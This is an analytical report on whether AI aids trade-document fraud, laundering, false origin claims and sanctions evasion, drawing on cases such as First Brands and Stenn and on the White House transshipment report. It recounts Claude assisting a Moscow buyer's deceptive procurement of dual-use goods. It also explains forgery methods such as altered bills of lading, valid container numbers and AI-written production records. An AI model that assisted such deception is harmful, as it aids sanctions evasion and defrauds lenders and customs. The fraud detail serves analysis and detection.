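FATF's scan describes four scenarios in which criminals might use AI to launder money. FATF says several draw on real cases. In the first, criminals generate fake invoices for professional services, so that transfers of stolen money look like payment for work. This is close to trade-based laundering but involves no goods. In the second, AI agents make small purchases, deposits and bets that move money through a series of accounts. In the third, AI agents move millions of dollars a month through gambling sites, and recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts. In the fourth, a sanctions-evasion specialist at a firm that sets up companies uses an AI system to find countries with weak controls and rank routes through them.

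FATF discusses trade documents only after these scenarios, in a passage about what is "conceivable". It imagines sanctions evaders who combine the methods above to falsify invoices and set up shell import-export firms with fake business records. They might also create websites for nonexistent suppliers, with product catalogues, shipping documents and email correspondence. Bhinder considers this kind of fictitious supply chain very laborious to build. AI could plausibly do much of that work, but it could not make a real carrier confirm the shipment. FATF gathers cases from governments around the world but gives no example of anyone having done this with trade papers.

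The Bureau's counts can sometimes seem like a substitute for such examples. Cuckney reports that suspicious documents at the Bureau's member banks rose 17.3% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, after a 12.3% rise the year before, for a total increase of about 32% in two years. GTR reported a similar yearly rise of 11.4% for the second quarter of 2024. Mainland China was the place of shipment for 48.9% of the suspect bills of lading in early 2025, about the same share as a year before, and the United Arab Emirates and India each accounted for around 8%.

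The Bureau does not attribute the increase to AI, and there are several reasons not to. It calls a bill of lading suspect when it cannot confirm that the shipment took place as described, so the count includes false bills from real carriers and agents as well as forgeries. The count also depends on how many documents banks choose to submit. Steel was the most common commodity among suspect bills in the second quarter of 2024, and China's steel exports had grown by almost 25% in the first half of that year, so part of the rise may reflect more trade. The timing doesn't fit well either, because OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in the last week of March 2025, when the quarter was almost over, and the count had already been climbing for at least two years.

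Other warnings are based on even less evidence. Trade Treasury Payments, summarising a report by Cleareye.ai, refers in its own words to "the rise of AI-generated forgeries" in 2025, including bills of lading and commercial invoices, but gives no case or number. The Maritime Executive's *AI Contributes to Surge in Cargo Theft and Freight Fraud* (2026) does not support its headline. The marine insurers and the transport security association behind the warning said that criminals' use of AI had not yet taken root, but they expected it to speed up document forgery and the theft of login details.

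Identity fraud in freight seems to be growing. ASIS International reports figures from IDScan.net, which sells identity checks, showing that suspected fraud rose from 0.53% of checks in the American cargo and logistics sector in 2023 to 1.66% in 2024 and 2.15% in 2025. Better forgery tools could explain some of the rise, but so could more thieves or a change in which companies buy the checks.

### Documented cases

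English-language reporting up to late 2026 does not appear to include any prosecution or customs seizure over AI-forged trade documents. Cases may have been reported in other languages or be recorded only in unpublicised police files.

Courts and prosecutors have dealt with AI forgery and impersonation in other settings. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) covers American charges against three people arrested in Europe, who allegedly defrauded companies of nearly $130 million. DL News describes a South Korean fraud suspect who misled legal officials with documents reportedly made with ChatGPT. Korabelov.info's *A man used ChatGPT to forge an MSEK certificate* describes a man in Ukraine who found a sample disability certificate online and replaced the details using ChatGPT and a graphics editor. He printed it at home and submitted it to avoid mobilisation, and a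 court fined him 17,000 hryvnias. The same method would work equally well on a scanned certificate of origin.

The lack of trade cases is weak evidence that forgers are not using AI. Prosecutors have to prove that a document is false, but they seldom need to prove which program made it. They did not mention AI when they announced the OnlyFake plea, although the site advertised its use of AI. Cases also take years. OnlyFake's creator pleaded guilty in February 2026 to running a site that started around 2021, so many forgers who took up the image models of 2025 would not be in court yet. Still, prosecutors do mention AI when it is central to a fraud, and if forgers were widely using it for trade documents, at least one case would probably have surfaced by now.

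AI companies are in some ways better placed to notice forgery, because they can see what users ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. The network ran romance, gambling and investment scams on individuals, and the documents were unrelated to trade. However, AI companies cannot see what users ask of open-weight models that are run privately.

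The closest documented case concerns procurement for sanctioned customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used its Claude models to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetometers and several thousand solar wafers for use in space. Claude drafted requests for quotes that presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. It also helped the manager find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, work out how much each would add to the price, and write to suppliers about deliveries. One message changed the recipient of an order that the correspondence described as already shipped.

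Anthropic does not report that the manager forged an invoice or bill of lading. The deception was in what the buyer told suppliers and in the route the goods would take, and AI reduced the work involved in both. The manager also automated much of the office work, including price searches that produced about 40 product links for each tender. In the model, this lowers the cost of finding intermediaries, whom a forged document cannot replace. Anthropic banned the account, but noted that each request looked ordinary on its own.

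## False invoices and phantom shipments

There is no published prosecution over AI-forged trade documents, so the best guide to what AI would add is how fraudsters have deceived lenders and banks without it. A better-looking document helps them only if someone inspects it, and in one recent fraud worth billions of dollars, hardly anyone checked the documents. Most of the well-documented cases concern lenders. Launderers use similar documents but usually have to satisfy a different reader.

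### An invoice for goods that never moved

A seller of taps that needs cash could write a $100,000 invoice to a well-known retailer that has ordered nothing, then sell the invoice to a factor, a company that buys unpaid invoices at a discount. The factor pays $95,000 now and expects $100,000 in 90 days. The seller then has to keep the factor from talking to the retailer and find $100,000 by the due date, perhaps by selling more false invoices. The fraud is easier if the "buyer" is a shell company the seller controls, because the shell can confirm the debt.

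The factor can examine the invoice, ask for a purchase order and delivery record, ask the buyer whether it owes the money, and watch who pays. Only the first two checks depend on how convincing the documents are. A launderer can use the same invoice without a lender by having the supposed buyer pay it with criminal money, and then the only person who reads it may be a bank employee questioning the transfer.

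First Brands, an American car-parts group that reported about $5 billion in annual sales, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) against its founder, Patrick James, brought under new management, alleges that the company sold factors inflated invoices, invoices for orders missing from its books, and the same invoice more than once. In one example from the complaint, a subsidiary billed General Motors $179.84, and ten days later an executive sent a factor a list that put the invoice at $9,271.25. The factor paid about $11.18 million for the package of invoices, which was worth about $2.3 million.

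Peter Brumbergs, a former First Brands executive, pleaded guilty and told a judge that he had inflated invoices and pledged the same collateral twice (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea*, 2026). The former finance chief has also pleaded guilty (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers*, 2026). Patrick James and his brother Edward, another former executive, have pleaded not guilty (Knauth, *Judge rejects First Brands’ plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*, 2026).

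The factors that financed First Brands typically never saw its invoices. According to GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, a court-appointed examiner found that First Brands submitted spreadsheets through a financing platform, and that lenders did not check the figures against the invoices in its database. Changing a figure in a spreadsheet was enough, so a perfectly forged invoice would have made no difference. Witnesses told the examiner that European lenders often took the data directly from a company's accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after finding problems with the information it gave them.

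According to Resistant AI, which sells document checks, a factoring company may begin by asking for invoices, purchase orders and delivery records but end up accepting an itemised list or a single total (RegTech Analyst, *AI exposes hidden risks in supply chain finance*).

Convincing forged invoices would have helped conceal the alleged fraud at First Brands in 2023. A factor asked for some of the invoices it had bought, a junior employee sent the genuine ones, and the factor's audit partner began asking about "huge" discrepancies, according to the indictment quoted by Truck Parts and Service in *Court filings detail alleged wrongdoing in First Brands' collapse* (2026). GTR's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder* reports that prosecutors also allege Patrick James then restricted certain lenders' emails to an inner circle, so that nobody junior would send accurate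 information by mistake.

The inner circle could have used an AI agent that edits PDFs to send invoices that matched the spreadsheet, even for a package of thousands. But First Brands issued the invoices itself and could have printed them for any amount in its own format, so AI would mainly have saved labour. An auditor who called General Motors would still have learned the real figure.

Control of the repayments mattered more than the documents. First Brands collected customers' payments itself and then paid the factors, and the examiner found that this let it repay one factor, Leucadia, with cash from new factoring. If customers had paid the factors directly, a missing payment would have exposed a false invoice, however convincing it looked.

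Appearance matters more when the fraudster has to imitate another company. Stenn, a British invoice-finance group, collapsed in late 2024 owing about $1 billion. One of its funding vehicles is now suing Jardine Norton, a Cardiff firm that sold Stenn invoices it had bought from its own clients. Atkins (2026) reported in *Stenn claims UK trade finance firm sold it fake invoices* that the claimant alleges 13 invoices were not genuine. About £6 million of invoices supposedly came from Genpower, a Welsh tool distributor, and the claimant says Genpower has confirmed that they were not real. They allegedly looked unlike Genpower's own invoices and reused the numbers of genuine ones that had gone to different customers for far smaller sums. The supposed debtors, including Amazon, had neither acknowledged nor paid them. Jardine Norton denies the claim and is preparing its own against Stenn. No court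 has yet tested the allegations.

If the claimant is right, a forger with one genuine Genpower invoice and a current AI model could have corrected the layout, and picking unused numbers would have been easy. But Stenn bought the invoices despite these alleged flaws. Better forgeries would mostly have made the later lawsuit harder to bring, and a call to Amazon would still have exposed them.

### Phantom shipments under a letter of credit

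A seller usually needs a false bill of lading to be paid for a phantom shipment under a letter of credit. Bhinder and Sharma (2022), in *Does a Beneficiary’s Reckless Presentation under Letters of Credit amount to Fraud?*, explain that only fraud by the beneficiary, the party claiming payment, releases the bank from its duty to pay on matching documents. The quality and consistency of the documents therefore matter more here than with a factor who reads a spreadsheet.

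TT Club, an insurer of transport and logistics companies, described two failed attempts, neither of which caused a financial loss, in *How fake documents can exploit gaps in trade finance* (2025). In one, authorities in Hong Kong flagged two consignments of cosmetics for Nigeria. Both came from the same shipper and cited the same container number, which matched no real container. In the other, two loads of scrap metal were supposedly travelling from Southampton, one to Vietnam and one to Egypt. Their bills also shared a container number, and banks found that neither load existed. One set of papers included a certificate of origin, a surveyor's report and an insurance certificate from an insurer that had been dissolved three years earlier.

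Cheap AI tools could have prevented these mistakes. Software can give each shipment its own container number with a valid check digit, and a language model with web access can look up whether an insurer still exists. The banks would then have had to check records outside the document set to find out whether the container was really in Southampton. TT Club's examples also include only forgeries that failed. A forger who used two different container numbers might have been paid, and would not appear in an insurer's warning.

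On paper, all four consignments travelled under house bills of lading, which come from a freight forwarder rather than the shipping line. A bank may know what a large carrier's bill looks like, but it is unlikely to know every small forwarder's layout. Someone forging a house bill therefore has less need to copy a real one accurately, and a plausible design is often enough.

Insurers that cover unpaid trade debts sometimes check whether a trade took place instead of relying on the documents. In *Fictitious trades and trade credit insurance claims*, the Berne Union, an association of credit insurers, describes how QBE defeated a multimillion-dollar claim in Singapore by showing that the trades were fictitious. Some policies require the policyholder to prove its part in a physical shipment, which more convincing documents alone can't do. By the time an insurer examines a claim, though, the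 lender has already paid out.

### One cargo, several sets of papers

A trader can borrow against a real cargo more than once. The trader ships steel, pledges the bill of lading to one bank, then obtains another bill for the same steel and pledges that to a second bank. Each bank can check the ship, the ports and the dates and find them all correct, because the steel did sail. Neither bank can tell from its own papers that the other set exists. If the trader defaults, both banks have a claim on the same cargo.

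The International Maritime Bureau found an international lender holding six bills of lading for 768 steel coils weighing 3,651 tonnes. The genuine bills showed 541 coils weighing 2,406 tonnes, GTR reported in 2024. The lender's bills overstated the number of coils by 42% and the weight by 52%. Cuckney said of the case that a charterer, a company that hires a ship and may issue bills for its cargo, had freely admitted issuing several bills for the same cargo. Nobody needed to imitate a document, because a party to the shipment was willing to write a false one.

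In another case, five banks separately sent the Bureau documents for one European trader's sugar shipments from India to North Africa. The Bureau found that the shipments had taken place several weeks earlier and that the charterer, which was closely related to the trader, had issued back-dated bills. GTR notes that shipping companies with close links to traders, sometimes unknown to the banks, also featured in the Balli Steel and Hin Leong frauds.

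Carriers and agents have different reasons to go along with this. A charterer in the trader's own group shares in the loan, while an independent port agent may just want to keep a customer. Discussing laundering through Singapore, Bhinder told Asian Legal Business (2024) that an easy margin and a low risk of detection encourage companies to join such schemes or at least to ask no questions. The lender bears the loss. According to Cuckney, ship owners will not recognise the clean bills that agents issue for damaged steel, which makes those bills useless as security. The lender may learn this only when it tries to claim the steel.

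A trader without a cooperative issuer has to forge the second bill of lading. An AI agent could do this by changing the quantity and the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) in the PDF of a genuine bill. Comparing the forged bill with shipping records probably wouldn't expose it, but asking the shipping line probably would.

Even without AI, skilled forgers faked documents designed to be hard to copy. Engineering News' *Paper trail on metal loans ended in fakes as banks lose millions* described forged versions of warehouse receipts, the documents that prove who owns stored metal. Genuine receipts often had holograms and secret codes, yet banks still faced losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

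It is easier to finance the same invoice twice than the same cargo, because a factor seldom asks for an original. Prosecutors allege that First Brands billed a customer $8,976.24, then sold the invoice to one factor with the amount listed as $17,826.26. Three days later, it allegedly sold the same invoice to another factor with the amount listed as $463,734.92, about 52 times the true figure. A third party comparing the two factors' lists would have caught this immediately, which is why registries of financed invoices exist. A forged PDF would have mattered only if a factor had asked to see the invoice.

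### Other people's shipments

A fraudster with no goods can obtain finance for a genuine shipment that has nothing to do with them. Cuckney calls this paper trading, in which people "shuffle copies of documents" to get the money. They might get the copies from a broker or an earlier deal. They add an invoice and a contract in their own names and present the shipment to a lender as their own.

The lender can confirm that the ship sailed, the cargo was aboard and the price was normal. Only the applicant's connection to the trade is false. A bill of lading that names other parties may not look odd, since traders often resell commodities at sea. To catch the lie, the lender has to ask the carrier or the real buyer who owns the cargo, or insist on the original negotiable bill.

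AI would probably help more with this scheme than with double pledging by a well-connected trader. The fraudster has no issuer willing to help, and only a few names have to change because most of the document is already true. AI agents made very similar edits in the loan-document study. But such an edit doesn't help if the lender demands the paper original.

A bank can agree in advance to pay under a letter of credit without seeing a bill of lading. Trade Treasury Payments' *Singapore Court rejects US$19 million deceit claim over letter of credit* describes a circular trade in gasoil, a type of diesel, begun by the trader Zenrock. If the original shipping documents were unavailable, the letter of credit let the seller draw payment with an invoice and a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover losses. The court found no false representation in the seller's letter of indemnity, so the case is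 not an example of fraud by the seller.

Some fraudsters use another company's name rather than claiming its shipment. GTR's *Fraudsters ‘impersonated BP and Total’ to obtain finance, Singapore court rules* covers companies created to pass as real traders. The defendants did not deny the impersonation but claimed that bank staff had suggested it so that the credit could fund prohibited trades in Iranian oil. The court found not "a single shred of evidence" for this. AI can now produce such a company's letterheads and correspondence in minutes, but a bank would discover the deception if it called the real BP on a number it had found independently.

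### The trade that looks wholly real

Bhinder argues that the most dangerous trade finance fraud is a transaction that looks entirely real. Goods and the money that finances them pass through different hands, across intermediaries and jurisdictions, so no one person knows everything about the trade. Contracts, invoices and bills of lading fill the gap with a credible account. When the commodity, ships and counterparties are all real, each check makes the lender more confident, although the cargo may belong to someone else or the trader may already have sold it.

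The cases mostly support this. The phantom scrap metal failed at the banks' checks, while First Brands raised billions on the strength of real factories, real customers and a long trading history. Zaks (2026), a receivables-finance consultant writing about First Brands, similarly argues that a lender's complete file shows that the expected documents exist, but cannot show that the debt exists or that only one lender has financed it. However, Bhinder's evidence comes from a lawyer's work on collapsed companies, so it leaves out crude forgeries that clerks reject immediately and good ones that nobody discovers.

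AI weakens the part of Bhinder's argument that relies on how much work it takes to invent a trade. An anonymous lender told GTR, in *Trade finance’s latest fraud problem*, that known fraudsters buy dormant companies for small fees, install little-known associates as executives and arrange trades among the companies to build up their balance sheets. The lender said those trades probably rest on recycled or fabricated invoices. A language model could write years of contracts, invoices and emails for such a network. If the companies really do invoice each other, the documents are authentic and a forgery detector would find nothing. But a recycled trade still has one advantage for a fraudster over an invented one, because a ship really carried the goods.

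### Fraud on lenders and laundering

In most of these cases, the false papers were used to obtain money from lenders, not to launder it. Laundering may follow the fraud, but it requires separate proof.

In the First Brands prosecution, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses the James brothers of fraud and of conspiracy to launder money (*First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, 2026). It alleges that Patrick James routed loans to companies he owned through a separate collections entity, so that the cash looked like ordinary customer receipts when it reached First Brands. Of all the allegations, this unproven one most resembles trade-based laundering, because the scheme would have disguised the source of money as trade.

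The Singapore impersonation ruling comes closer to a court finding about moving criminal money. The proceeds of the fraud went into gold bars. Another company under the same control quickly bought the bars, which ended up in safe deposit boxes. The trade papers were used to get the money out of the bank, and the gold helped to hide it. An English High Court judgment of April 2026, described by Trade Treasury Payments (2026), concerned fabricated HSBC UK invoices. The court found that a $3.75 million payment had been recycled from the proceeds of the fraud.

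Stenn is harder to classify. Trade Treasury Payments' *Something's rotten with the state of invoice financing* reports that companies named as buyers disowned invoices that someone had nevertheless paid on time. It suggests this was probably a Ponzi scheme, with new money repaying old. A launderer could leave the same pattern. In the tap example, the launderer would receive $95,000 from a respectable lender, then have the fake buyer pay that lender $100,000 of criminal money. Telling the two apart would require evidence of where the repayments came from.

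A convincing invoice would be more useful to this launderer than to a desperate borrower, whose forgery is likely to be discovered when the money runs out. The launderer always pays on the due date, so the factor has little reason to look at the invoice again.

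## False declarations of origin

An importer who lies about origin misstates the country the goods come from, which customs uses to set the duty. The importer may still buy real goods at a fair price and pay for them in full, whereas the frauds on lenders all depended on convincing someone that a debt or a cargo existed.

Suppose an importer buys $500,000 of taps from a country whose taps face a 60% duty, while taps from a neighbouring country face 20%. Declaring the true origin costs $300,000 in duty and declaring the neighbouring country costs $100,000, so the false declaration saves $200,000. If the importer also halves the price on the invoice, the duty falls to $50,000. Some goods face much higher rates because governments add anti-dumping duties when they find that foreign sellers have sold goods at unfairly low prices. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) cites anti-dumping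 rates of up to 336.69% on Chinese quartz surfaces, or about $1.68 million on $500,000 of goods.

The earlier model of one shipment needs a small change here, because an importer that is caught pays the $200,000 it already owed and loses only the penalty and legal costs. If those come to $400,000, lying is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 33%, ignoring the cost of sending the goods through the neighbouring country. Cutting the price of the papers from $2,000 to $20 raises that break-even point by only a third of a percentage point, so generative AI matters here mainly if it makes detection less likely.

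The saving appears in the importer's books as an ordinary profit margin, so the importer may hardly need to launder it.

### How customs decides where goods were made

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, a good originates in the country where it was wholly obtained, as with a harvested crop. If more than one country was involved in producing it, it originates where it was last substantially transformed. The agreement covers ordinary and anti-dumping duties. Free trade agreements set their own, often stricter, rules for their lower, preferential duty rates.

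Governments differ over what counts as substantial. *Rules of Origin* (2016), a set of course materials on WTO law, lists three tests in use.

One test of origin is whether production changes the goods' tariff code. In MITI's *Product Specific Rules*, the Malaysian trade ministry's copy of one agreement's rules, the first two digits of the code are the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Unworked brass is under heading 7403 and taps are under 8481, so a factory that casts taps from imported brass changes the heading. A factory that screws together imported tap parts changes only the subheading, so its taps would fail a rule that requires a new heading.

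Another test measures local content by value, typically as the price minus the cost of foreign materials, divided by the price. A $20 tap with $13 of foreign parts has 35% local content and fails a 40% requirement. If the factory's records list the same parts at $11, local content becomes 45% and the tap qualifies. A false figure on one supplier's invoice can therefore change the legal origin of a whole shipment.

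The remaining test names an operation, such as cutting and sewing for clothes, that must take place in the country.

To determine origin, the United States considers whether processing has fundamentally changed the product's form, character or use. The policy analyst Irvan Maulana writes in Asia Times that repackaging normally doesn't qualify, while assembly sometimes does, depending on its complexity. The White House complains that this standard is inconsistent because it comes from customs case law instead of a precise statute.

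People can also honestly disagree about whether a product meets the standard. *It Was a Great Scam While It Lasted* (Navarro, 2026) describes a recliner from a real Vietnamese factory with thousands of workers. The motor arrives finished from China and is bolted in at the factory. Navarro, the White House trade adviser, objects that the "Made in Vietnam" claim cuts the tariff on the motor by 25 percentage points. But if fitting the motor makes it part of a new product, the claim may be correct.

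### Who certifies origin, and what importers must keep

The World Customs Organization (2015) compared 149 free trade agreements and distinguished four systems for certifying origin. A government office or a body it authorises, such as a chamber of commerce, may issue each certificate; exporters with prior approval may write a declaration on their own commercial documents; any exporter may sign a certificate; or the importer may certify the goods. Chambers still issue millions of certificates a year, according to ICC's *Certificates of Origin Guidelines*. However, Freight News reports that the World Customs Organization's guidelines encourage traders to certify origin themselves. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a scheme that lets certified exporters do this across the region (ASEAN, 2021).

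Malaysia and Vietnam centralized the issuing of certificates of origin when American tariffs rose in 2025. In May of that year, Malaysia's trade ministry took over from chambers of commerce and business associations as the only issuer of non-preferential certificates for goods bound for the United States. Vietnam's trade ministry took back the issuing of several types of certificate from the country's chamber of commerce. A single issuer can compare all of a factory's applications with what the factory could plausibly make. But if the ministry accepts false production records, it will still issue a genuine certificate with a false origin.

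Delays in issuing certificates of origin can also hurt honest exporters. In August 2026, such delays disrupted Vietnamese seafood and footwear exports and put preferential tariffs at risk, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *C/O delays threaten seafood and footwear exports* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam exporters urge urgent action over certificate of origin issuance delays* (2026) reported that industry groups had asked the government to step in.

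Under the eCFR's *Recordkeeping*, US importers must generally keep records for five years from entry, and customs can require them to produce the entry records within 30 days. Records include correspondence, accounts and technical data, including photographs. Importers need to keep packing lists for only 60 days after the release period, so the counts and weights may be gone before an audit starts. An importer that claims a preference under the US–Colombia agreement must also keep the exporter's or producer's certification for at least five years, according to the eCFR.

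Importers may store records electronically if they guard against alteration. These safeguards protect a record after it is filed, but cannot show that it was true when it was written.

### Forged certificates, false records and false declarations

The exporter could forge a certificate of origin for the taps or obtain a genuine one by giving the issuer false production records. Alternatively, the importer could declare the wrong country without using a certificate.

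AI makes it easier to forge a certificate of origin, but customs can ask the chamber of commerce whether it issued that certificate for those goods. The forgery works only if customs doesn't ask or someone at the chamber falsely confirms it.

AI probably helps most with false production records. To show that a factory cast the taps, an exporter might submit a bill of materials (a list of the parts and raw materials in each product), invoices for local brass, cost sheets, production logs and photographs of the workshop. A language model can write a year of the documents from one set of invented figures, and an image model can produce the photographs. If the issuer accepts them, it grants an authentic certificate, so customs will find nothing wrong if it calls the chamber or checks a digital signature.

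An importer can falsely declare origin by entering the wrong country on the customs form, and AI is of almost no help with that step. It becomes useful if customs asks for proof, because the 30 days allowed for a response are plenty of time for a model to draft records for a shipment that has already arrived.

Some false declarations also need false labels, which require only a label printer. Police in Da Nang accused a company of labelling Chinese dried seaweed as Vietnamese, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Police bust operation disguising Chinese dried seaweed as Vietnamese products* (2026). Tomas's *Massive Fake "Made in Thailand" Smuggling Ring Busted at Laem Chabang Port* (2026) describes a Thai customs operation against goods falsely presented as Thai. Vietnamese customs officers at Lang Son, near the Chinese border, found misdeclared and undeclared goods in a transit cargo, including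 lighters, sandals and car door handles, and suspected false Vietnamese origin (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Hải quan phát hiện lô hàng quá cảnh* (2026)).

### Why factory evidence matters more than the certificate

A certificate of origin records someone's conclusion about where the goods came from. Careful investigators read the factory's records because they contain the evidence for that conclusion, and careful fraudsters forge them for the same reason.

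Production records are useful because an investigator can check them against each other and against the physical world. A workshop with four casting machines, each making 200 taps a day, can produce about 240,000 taps in a 300-day year. If it has certified a million for that year, most of them were made elsewhere. A forger who anticipates this check can invent more machines or a subcontractor, and AI makes the extra paperwork almost free. But investigators can still compare the records with the power company's bills and customs data on the factory's imports of finished taps, and check whether its brass supplier exists.

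Photographs are weaker evidence unless the investigator can tie them to a place and a date. They used to show at least that someone had access to a factory, but image models have largely removed that assurance.

The strongest cases use evidence that the exporter doesn't control. Maulana describes a 2024 decision in which US customs found substantial evidence that an importer had brought Chinese xanthan gum, a food thickener, through Indonesia without paying anti-dumping duties. The evidence included a shipment trail and the producer's capacity. In 2025, Indonesian officials went with American investigators to five factories that made solar cells, solar panels and cryptocurrency mining equipment, to check their claims of Indonesian origin. A site visit can reveal that a factory has no production line, even if it has convincing AI-forged documents, but a factory that makes some of its exports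 can still pass off imported goods as its own.

The law firm Arnold & Porter advises legitimate importers to prepare for this kind of scrutiny by keeping bills of materials, production and capacity records, proof that the factory bought its inputs, and routing information (*White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims*, 2026).

### The White House report

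The White House trade office published *The Great Transshipment Scam* on 13 August 2026. Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, which is legal unless someone uses it to disguise their origin. The White House associates more than 40 countries with a high risk of illegal transshipment and groups them into three tiers. The top tier includes Canada, the European Union, India, Japan and Mexico. The second is Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam, which the White House considers more closely tied to Chinese supply chains. The third consists of smaller economies such as Cambodia, Panama and Jordan.

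It gathers five estimates of the annual value of the trade involved.

| Source of estimate | Annual value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouted trade, from a statistical model of 2023 data |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Products where China lost share of US imports while a third country gained it and bought a larger share from China |
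| Exiger, a supply-chain software firm | $75 billion | Midpoint between $51.1 billion of flagged shipments and an upper bound of about $100 billion |
| US Commerce Department | $109 billion | The fall in imports from China in 459 product categories where other countries' sales rose |
| Altana, a supply-chain software firm | $303 billion | Goods that pass through an intermediary facility, possibly including legitimate processing |

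The White House warns that these figures use different definitions and are not directly comparable, but argues that they all point the same way. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the figures include some lawful trade.

Over the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, US customs found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments after releasing them, compared with 93,744 in the 526 days before. The revenue it assessed on them rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. The count includes every kind of discrepancy, not only false origin, and depends on how closely customs checked as well as how much importers cheated. The average assessment per shipment fell from about $102,000 to $80,000 even though tariffs had risen, which suggests that customs was catching more small cases.

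Penalties matter as much as detection. In *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Carrie Owens, a former head of enforcement operations at US customs, says the government lacks the tools to punish foreign owners of importing companies that have no assets in the United States. Such a company loses little if caught, so even frequent detection may not deter it. An executive order of 3 June 2026 directs customs to tighten the rules on who can import and to require larger bonds and more assets in the country.

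In its account, the White House describes AI only as a tool for customs. The planned "Detective Border" would combine data on shipment routes, company ownership and factory capacity with X-ray images of containers to identify suspicious shipments, a form of statistical targeting that customs services already use. The White House gives no example of an AI-forged certificate or production record.

### Objections to the report

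Several critics object to the report's definition of transshipment. In *Why the White House’s China Transshipment Claims Look Like a Red Herring*, Srivastava (2026), a former Indian trade official, argues that the word normally means unloading and reloading unchanged cargo, and that the White House lumps fraud together with ordinary manufacturing by stretching the word to cover assembly, testing and finishing. The White House says that some of the shift away from China is legitimate, but Arnold & Porter find that its broader rhetoric obscures the difference between legitimate and illegitimate shifts.

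The more serious problem is that trade statistics can look the same whether goods are made in a country or only relabelled there. If a Vietnamese factory starts importing Chinese brass parts and exporting taps to the United States, China's share of Vietnamese imports rises and so does Vietnam's share of American imports. Maulana points out that relabelled Chinese taps would leave the same pattern. Maulana also notes that the White House publishes no threshold or formula for its tiers, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

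*Exports in Disguise* (Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, 2025) shows how estimates of rerouting depend on whether trade is matched by country, province or firm. Using transaction records, it counts a product, identified by its eight-digit code, as rerouted if it went from China to Vietnam and from Vietnam to the United States within the same quarter. Matching across the whole country classed 16.5% of Vietnam's 2021 exports to the United States as rerouted, or about $15.9 billion. The share fell to 6.5% when both shipments had to involve the same province, and to 1.7%, or about $1.6 billion, when they had to involve the same firm.

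The national figure is too high because it counts taps that a Hanoi wholesaler imports for local hotels as rerouted if a factory 1,000 miles away exports its own taps. The firm figure is probably too low because one company can import the goods and a sister company can relabel and export them. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the provincial figure. They found that American tariffs increased rerouting by about a fifth at the provincial level, and that Chinese-owned firms accounted for 61.4% of the increase measured within firms.

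The Commerce Department adapted this method for a narrower estimate than the one in the table. It counted $67 billion of goods as transshipped through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025 by matching arrivals and departures by product, local region and quarter. This is better evidence than the country tiers, but it still can't show whether the goods that left a region were the same ones that arrived.

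The International Monetary Fund's *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World* (2025) studied six Asian economies and found that Vietnam's exports to the United States in strategic sectors contained more domestic value than before, which suggests production had moved there. For the other five, the evidence was not enough to distinguish new production from rerouting.

Srivastava uses trade figures to defend India's pump and compressor makers, whom the White House singles out. India exported $414.5 million of liquid pumps to the United States in 2025–26 and imported $326.4 million from China, so Chinese pumps could not account for all of its American sales. The compressor figures support the argument less well, because India sold $335.4 million of air pumps and compressors to the United States and bought $1.63 billion from China, enough to cover the exports if someone were relabelling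 them. The figures don't show that anyone did, and Srivastava is right that the White House names no Indian exporter or fraudulent shipment.

The amount of lost duty is also disputed. The White House puts the average tariff on Chinese goods near 50% and assumes that a false origin saves 25 to 45 percentage points. Rogelberg cites an average of about 23% from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. If that average is more accurate, a typical false origin saves less than the White House's lowest assumption, though the two figures may measure different things. False declarations are profitable because tariffs differ between countries, and the White House acknowledges that the differences it introduced in 2025 can increase the incentive.

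Governments have responded differently. Ang's *China, the EU, and Singapore are pushing back* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson said the bloc's rules were not "up for negotiation", while Singapore stressed that it does not condone fraud. Vietnam is working with Washington against illegal transshipment, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Fraude douanière* (2026). South Korea's customs agency had already found 29.5 billion won (about $21 million) of origin violations in the first quarter of 2025, with 97% of the goods bound for the United States.

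The plan to find false origins with AI is itself vulnerable to falsified data. Altana's chief executive, Evan Smith, told the Financial Times columnist Alan Beattie (2026) that traders can easily falsify the data they declare, so origin rules work only if inspectors can verify what happened earlier in the supply chain. Ryan Petersen, who runs the logistics company Flexport, added that data on how long a shipment stayed in a port don't show what happened to it there. He expects customs to press brokers to vet their clients, much as banks do, which would raise costs. Brokers who can't visit a factory would have to ask for its records and photographs, the documents that AI makes easiest to fake.

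## Sanctions evasion with false trade papers

Sanctions forbid dealings with particular countries, companies, people or ships, and export controls forbid selling certain goods to certain buyers without a government licence. A sanctions evader therefore usually could not have made the trade with honest papers, whereas an importer who lies about origin to save duty could have made the same purchase honestly by paying more. The evader has to hide whichever fact would stop the trade, but everything else in the papers can be true.

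| What the papers hide | Where it appears | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The cargo's origin | Bill of lading, cargo manifest, certificate of origin | Satellite pictures of the loading port |
| The ship's identity or status | Registration, insurance and safety certificates | The records of the country whose flag it flies |
| The end user, who will finally use the goods | End-user statement, purchase order, invoice | A visit to the supposed user |
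| The nature of the goods | Invoice, packing list, customs declaration | Opening the boxes |

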